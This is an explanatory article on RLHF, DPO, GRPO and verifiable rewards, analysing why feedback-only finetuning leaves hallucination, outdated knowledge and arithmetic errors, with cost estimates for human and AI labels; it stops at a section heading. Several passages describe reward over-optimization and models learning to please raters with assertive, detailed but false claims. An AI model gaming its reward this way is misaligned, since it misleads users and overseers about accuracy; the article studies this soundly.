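# Why finetuning language models on feedback leaves hallucination, outdated knowledge and weak arithmetic, and how feedback from tools is meant to help

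## Finetuning on feedback and the three failures

Finetuning on feedback is a stage of training for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model generates responses, people or programs judge them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the better-rated ones more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build the first ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF greatly improved models' tone and their ability to follow instructions, but it did much less to fix three faults: the models invented facts, they knew nothing more recent than their training data, and they made arithmetic mistakes.

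### From raw text to a finetuned model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Most of what the model can later say about the world comes from this stage.

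A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a finetuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but finetuning changed the form of the answer.

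The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022. The model first trains on some 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people, using the same next-token method, until it answers questions reliably. It then generates two or more responses to a prompt, and a person gives feedback by marking which is better. InstructGPT's developers did this for about 33,000 prompts.

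People cannot sit beside the training run and judge every response, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

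Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the collected comparisons. If the response that the person chose already leads by two points, this loss is 0.13. If it trails by two, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the reward model is larger. The score combines everything about the response into one number. Lambert notes that the reward model has to score an explanation of opportunity cost for clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness together, with no definitive correct answer to compare against.

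In the last step the reward model takes over from the human judges. The model in training, which researchers call the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to achieve the following:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

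Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and E is the average over both. The first term is the average score. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. It measures this movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

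The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without it, optimization tends to produce poor text that the reward model scores highly, a problem known as over-optimization.

This objective has an exact solution, and it makes the role of β easier to see:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the better one becomes about 7 times as probable as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as probable when β is 0.1. A response that the reference model almost never generates needs a very large reward to become common.

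### DPO, GRPO and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, does without the separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, that common term cancels, and the loss for one human comparison needs only probabilities that the two models can compute themselves:

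loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β log [π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)] )

Let y_c be the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Training increases the probability of y_c relative to that of y_r, compared with the reference model. This does not guarantee that y_c itself becomes more probable. In practice, both probabilities can fall, with that of y_r falling further, and it is not clear which other responses become more probable.

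Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, works on fresh samples. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's reward counts relative to the rest of the group:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The update makes the successful answer more probable and the others less probable. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. GRPO uses less memory than PPO, the older standard algorithm, which needs an additional network to estimate how well a response is going.

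Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects a response, instead of from a model of human preferences. Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 project that coined the name in 2024, gives the example of summing all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. RLVR is easy to combine with GRPO, and DeepSeek's R1, which made RLVR famous in January 2025, used both.

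These methods also differ in when the responses are generated. Offline training, which includes ordinary DPO, uses a fixed collection of responses and judgments gathered beforehand, often from other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. In online training, the current policy generates responses during the run, and something must judge them immediately. GRPO and RLVR are normally online, and DPO also has online versions.

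Online training takes more resources, but its feedback addresses mistakes the policy currently makes, whereas an offline collection may record another model's mistakes. Lambert mentions this as one suggested reason why online methods seem able to reach higher performance. A calculator or search engine used as an automatic judge can score an offline collection once, without time pressure, but in online training it has to score new responses as fast as the policy produces them.

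### Invented facts, old facts and wrong sums

A hallucination is a confidently stated claim that is false or has no support. For example, a model asked for research on an obscure disease may cite a nonexistent article with a plausible title, two authors, a journal and a page range. The alternative is abstention, which means answering "I don't know."

How often this happens depends heavily on the questions and on the definition. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, keeps a running table of results for a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. The lowest rates at the end of 2026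 are 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+.

Those scores are the best, not typical, and the model with the highest accuracy is not among them. That model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 percent of questions correctly and has a net score of 46 on a scale from −100 to 100. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, then it answered about 22 percent of questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon knows less but has the highest net score, 54, because it guesses less. By the same arithmetic, it got only about 59 percent of questions right but fewer than 5 percent wrong.

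Scores have still risen since the benchmark came out in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The questions have since been revised, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. But the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the rise.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model that improved without knowing more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the small reasoning model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly without web access. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, leaving about half the questions unanswered. These hallucination rates, 75 and 26 percent, are evidently shares of all questions, so they can't be compared directly with Artificial Analysis's figures.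 Not every new release abstains more often. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on questions it had to answer without looking anything up. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Outdated knowledge is a different fault, because the answer was once true. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. If a model with a cutoff in June 2024 is asked in December 2026 who is president of the United States, it will say Joe Biden if it relies on its weights alone. Feedback-only finetuning, in which ratings or comparisons of the model's outputs are the only new signal and nobody supplies documents or tools, is poorly suited to fixing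 this. A rater can mark the old name down, but the low rating doesn't supply the new name.

Models at the end of 2026 still have knowledge cutoffs, but the products built on them now look things up. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, while many requests to GPT-5 from other companies' software come with no browsing tool. OpenAI therefore trained the models both to browse effectively for current information and to hallucinate less when they rely only on their weights. The same model can therefore be up to date in one product and two years behind in another.

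Weak arithmetic can produce wrong answers that look right to someone skimming them. For example, the product of 4,729 and 386 is 1,825,394, but a model that generates the digits from left to right, without intermediate steps, may write 1,827,394. This has the right length and the right first and last digits, but a digit in the middle is wrong.

This describes the models of 2022 and 2023, and small models today. Frontier models now prove results in research mathematics. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in tests before the November release, Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it in a form that a computer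 can check line by line. Arithmetic is still a useful test case because the right answer is never in dispute.

The three failures may be connected by how easily a person comparing two fluent responses can miss an invented article, a former president named as the current one or a wrong digit. Training can do little about errors that don't affect the ratings. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in their survey of correction methods, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, point out that hallucinated text is often plausible enough to be hard for people to detect. They add that human feedback is expensive and cannot arrive instantly, which is awkward for online training. These limitations apply less to external programs. A code interpreter returns an error message within moments, and a search engine can find a source that contradicts a claim.

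Arithmetic errors declined during the years when RLVR spread, which fits this account. But models also got larger and learned to reason at length over the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence. The claim to be tested is that these failures persist because the feedback never covered them, and that tools can supply the missing feedback.

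## Why a property that nobody rated is not trained

Suppose the people comparing a model's answers judge only how the answers sound. Training then pushes the model toward the tone they prefer and does not directly reward accuracy. Accuracy may still change, because answers in one tone can be right more often than answers in another. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the size of this side effect.

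### How a reward for style changes accuracy

The exact solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp( r / β ) and divides by Z. Now sort the possible responses to a prompt by style, s, and let the reward depend on style alone. All responses in one style then have the same factor exp( r(s) / β ), whether they are right or wrong, and this factor cancels out of the share that is right:

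P*(correct | s) = P_ref(correct | s)

Accuracy within each style stays exactly as it was. Training changes only how often the model uses each style, multiplying its share of the answers by w(s) = exp( r(s) / β ) / Z. If a(s) is the accuracy of answers in style s, overall accuracy changes by

Σ P_ref(s) · ( w(s) − 1 ) · a(s)

which is the covariance of w and a under the reference model. It is positive if the raters' favorite styles are the more accurate ones, negative if they are the less accurate ones, and zero if style and accuracy are unrelated.

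For example, suppose half of the reference model's answers to a question are assertive and half are hedged with phrases like "I think" or "probably". The assertive answers are right 60 percent of the time and the hedged ones 80 percent, so overall accuracy is 70 percent. Raters give assertive answers one point more, whether or not they are correct, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of an assertive answer over a hedged one by e², about 7.39. The assertive share rises from 50 to 88 percent (7.39 / 8.39), and accuracy falls to 0.88 × 60 + 0.12 × 80, or about 62.4 percent.

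If an answer also gets one point for being correct, one that is both assertive and correct gains a factor of e⁴, about 54.6, over one that is neither, and accuracy rises to 92.5 percent.

| Kind of answer | Reference model | Reward for assertiveness | Reward for assertiveness and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, correct | 30% | 52.8% | 78.3% |
| Assertive, wrong | 20% | 35.2% | 7.1% |
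| Hedged, correct | 40% | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| Hedged, wrong | 10% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| **All correct answers** | **70%** | **62.4%** | **92.5%** |

(Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.) The raters lose almost nothing in getting this, since about 85 percent of the answers are still assertive.

With a β of 0.1, nearly every answer would be assertive and accuracy would fall to 60 percent. It could fall no further, because the style reward is never higher for a wrong assertive answer than for a right one. If raters instead preferred hedged answers by the same margin, accuracy would rise to 77.6 percent without anyone checking a fact.

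All of this describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. Accuracy within a style can therefore drift in a direction the formula doesn't predict. "Not trained" means that nothing steers the property, though it may still change.

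### When the right answer never comes up

The 92.5 percent depends on the reference model already giving plenty of right answers. A reward of R for correctness multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(R / β). With R at 1 and β at 0.5, if the reference model gives a right answer once in a million tries, the best policy gives it about seven times in a million. Raising it to even odds would take a reward of 6.9. If the reference model gives the right answer with probability exactly zero, no reward is large enough to make the best policy give it.

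Reinforcement learning has trouble well before that, because it learns only from responses the policy generates. If the policy answers a prompt 16 times, the chance that a one-in-a-million answer appears among them is about 1 in 60,000. If it does not appear, every answer gets the same zero reward, and under GRPO the group provides no learning signal. Li and Ng (2025) prove the extreme case in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. When right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer has a gradient of zero, so training does not change it.

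OpenAI described InstructGPT's training similarly. It wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but has a limited ability to teach new ones, because it uses less than 2 percent of the compute and data that went into pretraining.

This limit affects the three failures differently. If a model sometimes multiplies correctly, a reward can make it do so more often. A reward can also correct some outdated answers. A model with a cutoff in June 2024 will sometimes name Donald Trump as the president in 2026, because he was already a candidate, and a reward could make that answer common. It could not do the same for the name of a mayor who was unknown until after the cutoff. Without a search, the model's best answer to who the mayor is would be "I don't know", which many graders score no higher than a wrong guess.

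Some hallucinations also concern facts the model has learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Without web access, eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist on 2.5 to 37 percent of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. With only two names to choose from, sampling several answers would usually produce the right one, so feedback on correctness should be able to help.

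Supplying more accurate answers from outside the model may not get around this limit. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this by having Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, write short biographies. They measured factual precision, the share of checkable claims in a response that evidence supports, with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into single claims and checks each one. The pretrained model scored 39.1 percent from its weights alone and 55.4 percent when it could consult retrieved documents. The researchers then trained the model with DPO, using the document-based biographies as the chosen responses and the unaided ones as the rejected responses. Precision without documents fell to 23.5 percent, and the average number of false claims per biography rose from 22 to 35.

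Every comparison in that training set favored the more accurate source, but the model still got worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the chosen biographies containing facts the model hadn't learned, so that training on them encouraged it to write about unfamiliar things in similar detail without learning the facts.

### When rated and unrated properties compete

In the worked example, accuracy fell only because assertive answers happened to be less accurate. Economists have studied a harsher case, in which effort spent on one goal leaves less for another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives the standard model. In it, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The employee dislikes risk, decides how to divide effort between tasks, and finds an extra hour on one task more tiring the more hours go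 into the others.

If an employer can measure only one of an employee's two tasks, a larger bonus for that task draws effort away from the other. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less of everything the test leaves out. If the unmeasured task is essential to the employer, and the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best bonus can be zero, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

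*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the problem of specifying rewards for AI as closely related to this one. A language model isn't paid and doesn't tire, so the comparison holds only to the extent that the properties of its answers compete with each other. But the advice to use weaker incentives has a direct counterpart in β. With β at 2 in the example above, the assertive share rises only to 62 percent, and accuracy falls only to 67.6 percent.

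*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) drops the employee's preferences but keeps the competition for a limited resource. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of the world's L attributes, but so does the use of the resource, so the attributes can't all increase forever. A machine optimizes a reward that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J is less than L. If the process settles down, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower one a little further and use the freed resource to raise its reward.

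Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system starts there and maximizes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total of the two measured attributes rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

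Their main theorem is stronger. Utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, an ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The second condition fails for accuracy, which can't go below zero percent, and the KL penalty stops the optimization long before the limit. So the theorem does not predict unlimited harm from finetuning on feedback. The two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss are more useful for language models. The first is to hold the ignored attributes constant, if the machine can, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. The KL penalty resembles this, but it penalizes all movement away from the reference model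 and protects no particular property. In the worked example, accuracy fell by 7.6 points even with the penalty. The second remedy is to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment, which requires someone to notice what has got worse.

### What preference scores capture

Whether this applies to real models depends on what the ratings measure. Early work mostly did not design them to measure truth. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods, sorted the methods' aims into helpfulness and harmlessness and mostly left out honesty, because none of the surveyed work addressed it directly. Ratings of overall quality could still reflect accuracy indirectly, if people mark down the errors they see.

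Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how far people do this. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. They then fitted a regression that predicted the overall rating from the errors. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's content also lowered it, but by much less.

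The crowdworkers' error labels are a weak point here, because noisy labels make a regression weight look smaller than it is. Agreement between the crowdworkers was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People may care about false claims but fail to spot them. This makes little difference for training, since a false claim that the rater missed doesn't change the score.

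Even a small reward for correctness has some effect. If correctness in the worked example earns 0.2 points and assertiveness earns 1, accuracy ends at 71.2 percent. That is just enough to cancel the accuracy lost by rewarding assertiveness, and far below the 92.5 percent reached when correctness earns a full point.

The worked example also assumed that raters like assertive answers, and Hosking and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 1,500 texts. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. New crowdworkers rated the results, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Overall, the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive texts. The crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts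 written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and contained fewer claims.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also strike people as assertive. There is only preliminary evidence on how training on this preference affects models. At equal quality ratings, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with online RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without online RLHF, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

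### Accuracy before and after finetuning

If ratings contain little about accuracy and reward qualities that compete with it, standard finetuning should leave models no more accurate than before, and possibly less. Lin and colleagues took a larger model, Llama-2 70B, through the usual steps. They finetuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on its own responses, with the finetuned model judging how well each response followed the instruction. The tests included biographies of 183 people.

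| Stage | Factual precision | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with example biographies in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After imitating human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After DPO for following instructions | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |

After DPO, an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of the previous stage 73 percent of the time on a general set of instructions. The biographies also grew 22 percent longer, gaining 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones. This is the kind of competition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since the judge favored detail and the model had few reliable details left to add.

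These numbers support the argument less than they first appear to. Most of the fall came in the imitation step, before any feedback. The drop in the DPO step was small, and on 241 fact-seeking instructions from a general test set, DPO raised precision from 38.6 to 41.6 percent. The judge was also a model rather than a person. Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta finetuned on its own proprietary data, did worse still on the biographies, at 33.2 percent, but slightly better than the imitation-only model on the fact-seeking instructions, at 39.3 percent. The safest reading is that standard finetuning makes models say more, and that precision falls most on subjects they know little about.

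Training on verifiable rewards offers another test, since a checker for mathematics or code scores only the final answer or the program's behavior. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, and checked the claims against Google search results.

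| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

The reasoning models' hallucination rates were about 10 and 13 points higher. QwQ also gave more supported claims, but R1 gave fewer, so longer answers can't fully explain the increase. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, still preferred R1's answers to V3's 55 percent of the time and QwQ's to Qwen's 68 percent of the time, so a developer who looked only at its verdicts would have seen an improvement.

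Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is reinforcement learning aimed mainly at mathematics and code, which overlooked factual accuracy. The comparison can't confirm or rule this out, because DeepSeek finetuned R1 in several rounds, any of which could have lowered its precision.

Li and Ng found the same pattern in six pairs of models on three tests of short answers and judgments. Two of the pairs already appear in the table above. In the other four, the reasoning model had only imitated R1's written solutions, so those pairs show that the problem can spread through imitation but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Li and Ng also read 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. This fits the argument, because a reward for the final answer does not directly penalize such steps.

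Learning to reason does not seem to cause hallucination by itself, because some later reasoning models hallucinate less than earlier ones. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to hallucinate less, and it gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, which is also a reasoning model.

### The case of InstructGPT

The best-known evidence against the argument is that InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF standard, became more truthful when it was finetuned on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. GPT-3 invented content in 41 percent of its answers and InstructGPT in 21 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful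 and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

But the roughly 40 contractors were told to consider truthfulness in their ratings, and in a closed-domain task they could check an answer against the text in front of them. When the criteria conflicted, they were to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Truthfulness therefore counted for something in the training data, though for less than in the final evaluation, so the argument predicts that it would improve.

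It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues' chart of invented content includes the intermediate model, which was trained only to imitate human-written answers, and that model invented less than the final one. The feedback step therefore increased invention on the tasks where raters could check most easily. Either the weight on truthfulness was too small to offset the preference for helpful-sounding answers, or the raters missed many of the inventions.

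InstructGPT therefore exposes a weakness in the argument but doesn't refute it. If every gain in accuracy counts as proof that raters noticed accuracy, and every loss as proof that they didn't, no result could count against the argument. A fair test would keep the model, the prompts and the training method the same and change only whether accuracy affects the feedback. Lin and colleagues came close to this when they added comparisons based on factual precision to the same DPO step. Precision rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points on all three test sets, and the automatic judge rated the answers about as highly as before.

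## What it costs to collect human feedback for every property

Developers could make human feedback cover accuracy by paying people to check it, as well as every other property they care about, such as relevance or completeness. But people paid to look for errors still miss many of them. The usual objection is the expense, though a large company could afford much of it.

### Estimating the bill

The cost of covering every property with human labels is a product of four numbers:

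cost = properties × labels per property × price per label × rounds of collection

Published figures give a plausible value for each. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error, so we assume ten properties. People compared InstructGPT's answers on about 33,000 prompts, so we assume 33,000 labels per property. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more. Meta collected preferences for its 2023 model Llama 2 in 14 stages, so we assume 14 rounds.

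10 × 33,000 × $1 × 14 = $4.62 million

Lambert adds that human feedback can cost more than $10 per prompt, and at $10 the total would be $46.2 million. With an AI judge at one cent per label, it would be $46,200.

Developers collect feedback in rounds because a reward model goes out of date. It learns from responses that an early version of the policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) call this problem staleness in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The standard fix is to collect comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model.

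The estimate assumes that each property needs its own set of labels and that nothing from an earlier round is worth keeping. Both assumptions make it too high, since someone who has read an answer can judge several properties at once. It also assumes that every label costs the same, which makes it too low for any property that takes research or expertise to judge.

The assumption that 33,000 labels are enough is reasonable for tone, because a reward model can learn from examples what a polite answer looks like. Labels on facts don't generalize in the same way, because marking a wrong birthplace in one biography barely helps the reward model judge the birthplace in the next. Unless the reward model has access to a source, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

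Developers have collected far more than 33,000 labels. Meta gathered over a million human comparisons for Llama 2. More recent figures are scarce because companies treat this data as a competitive advantage. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference data released for models, and HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, has about 40,000 comparisons. The largest open collections now rely mostly on AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs. Its AI labelers received the same guidelines as the human annotators, with up to eight labeled examples, and some could search the web in the final stage.

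A large developer can therefore afford a bill of $4.6 million. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as small. For a university group, even the $33,000 for one round of labels for one property is a serious expense.

### What a label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues calculated the cost of comparing two summaries. A human annotator had to read 304 words on average, which cost 67 cents at Google Cloud's labeling rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. An AI comparison used 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and they ran each comparison twice, with the summaries in both orders, because models tend to favor one position. At GPT-4's prices, the two runs cost 6 cents. The calculation leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeling.

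They also tested whether the cheaper AI labels worked as well. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to the starting model's summaries 71 percent of the time. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73 percent. In a direct comparison, the two trained models tied. But the evaluators ranked summaries by overall quality, so the test shows only that AI labels can replace human labels of general preference. If people overlook false claims when they compare answers, AI labels that match their choices won't penalize those claims either.

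Two studies give prices for simpler labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people with GPT-5.2 at spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated the cost of labeling sentiment with models of different sizes.

| Task | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two summaries (2023) | $0.67 | $0.06 |
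| Marking hate speech in a comment (2026) | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Labeling sentiment (2026) | £0.41, for three crowdworkers | $0.0025 to $0.36 |
| Comparing two responses (2026) | $1 or more | under $0.01 |

The price of judging sentiment depends heavily on the judge. The low figure is for a model running on the researchers' own hardware. The high figure is for GPT-5.2 Pro, which costs only about a third less than the three crowdworkers.

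Expert labels cost much more. Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI models, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, a ten-minute check costs about $14 before Mercor's fee.

Fact-checking a long answer is expensive even without experts, because the checker has to look up every claim. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies against Wikipedia. Checking a biography cost $4, and the biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the model, so each fact cost 10 to 15 cents. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), freelancers with fact-checking experience earned $2 for a paragraph of about 21 facts, or roughly 10 cents a fact.

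Automated checking is cheaper, though estimates of the saving vary. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which looks up each claim with Google searches, and reported that it cost about a twentieth of the $4 human price. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE cost 49 cents per answer, about an eighth of the human price, and took 28 minutes. Their own system, BAFE, searches Google only for claims it can't confirm on Wikipedia. It cost 7 cents and took 7 minutes. The automated version of FActScore cost 2 cents and took 40 seconds, but agreed with human checkers least often. The human and automated prices come from different sets of answers, so these ratios are rough.

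In online training, the delay matters more than the price. Suppose a policy answers each of InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts 16 times, for a total of 496,000 answers. At $4 an answer, human checkers would cost about $2 million. At the wages Min and colleagues paid, $4 buys 10 to 16 minutes of work, so the checking would take roughly 100,000 hours, and each update would have to wait for its results. BAFE could check the same answers for about $33,000. It is still slow, at seven minutes per answer, but many copies can run at once.

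### Several properties in one reading

Asking about more properties doesn't always cost proportionally more. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had crowdworkers read answers to factual questions alongside passages containing the relevant information. The workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, marked claims that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and noted missing information. This took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. The same workers took as long to compare four answers by overall quality, and were paid the same.

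Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model scores every phrase, and the factual model every sentence, at +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The total is

reward = 0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factual scores) + 0.3 × (completeness score)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Each score arrives at the end of the phrase or sentence it concerns. If the second of three sentences is false, the factual part is 0.5 × (1 − 1 + 1) = 0.5, and the algorithm can tell which sentence lost the points. An overall preference score arrives only once, at the end of the answer.

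In a human evaluation, the model trained this way made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. Evaluators also rated its answers better overall in 30.5 percent of cases and worse in 24.5 percent, with the rest tied. But training on overall preferences had already reduced factual errors a great deal. The workers who gave those preferences could see the passages and were told to consider every error they could find, so accuracy affected their choices.

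Wu and colleagues also repeated the training without the factual reward, keeping everything else the same, which is close to a direct test of what happens to a property that nobody rates. The factual reward model classified 73.5 percent of sentences as free of factual errors before training, 82.5 percent after training on all three rewards, and 64 percent after training without the factual one. Without that reward, the model had learned to answer briefly and directly without drawing on the passages, which earned high relevance scores but led to many invented facts. The measurement is imperfect because the factual reward model classified only 78 percent of sentences correctly and was itself used in the full training. Still, a fall this large when only that reward is missing is good evidence that accuracy can suffer when nobody rates it.

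The price was low because the workers already had the relevant passages and only had to compare each claim with them. Without the passages, checking facts would cost closer to Min and colleagues' $4 an answer.

### Errors that paid raters miss

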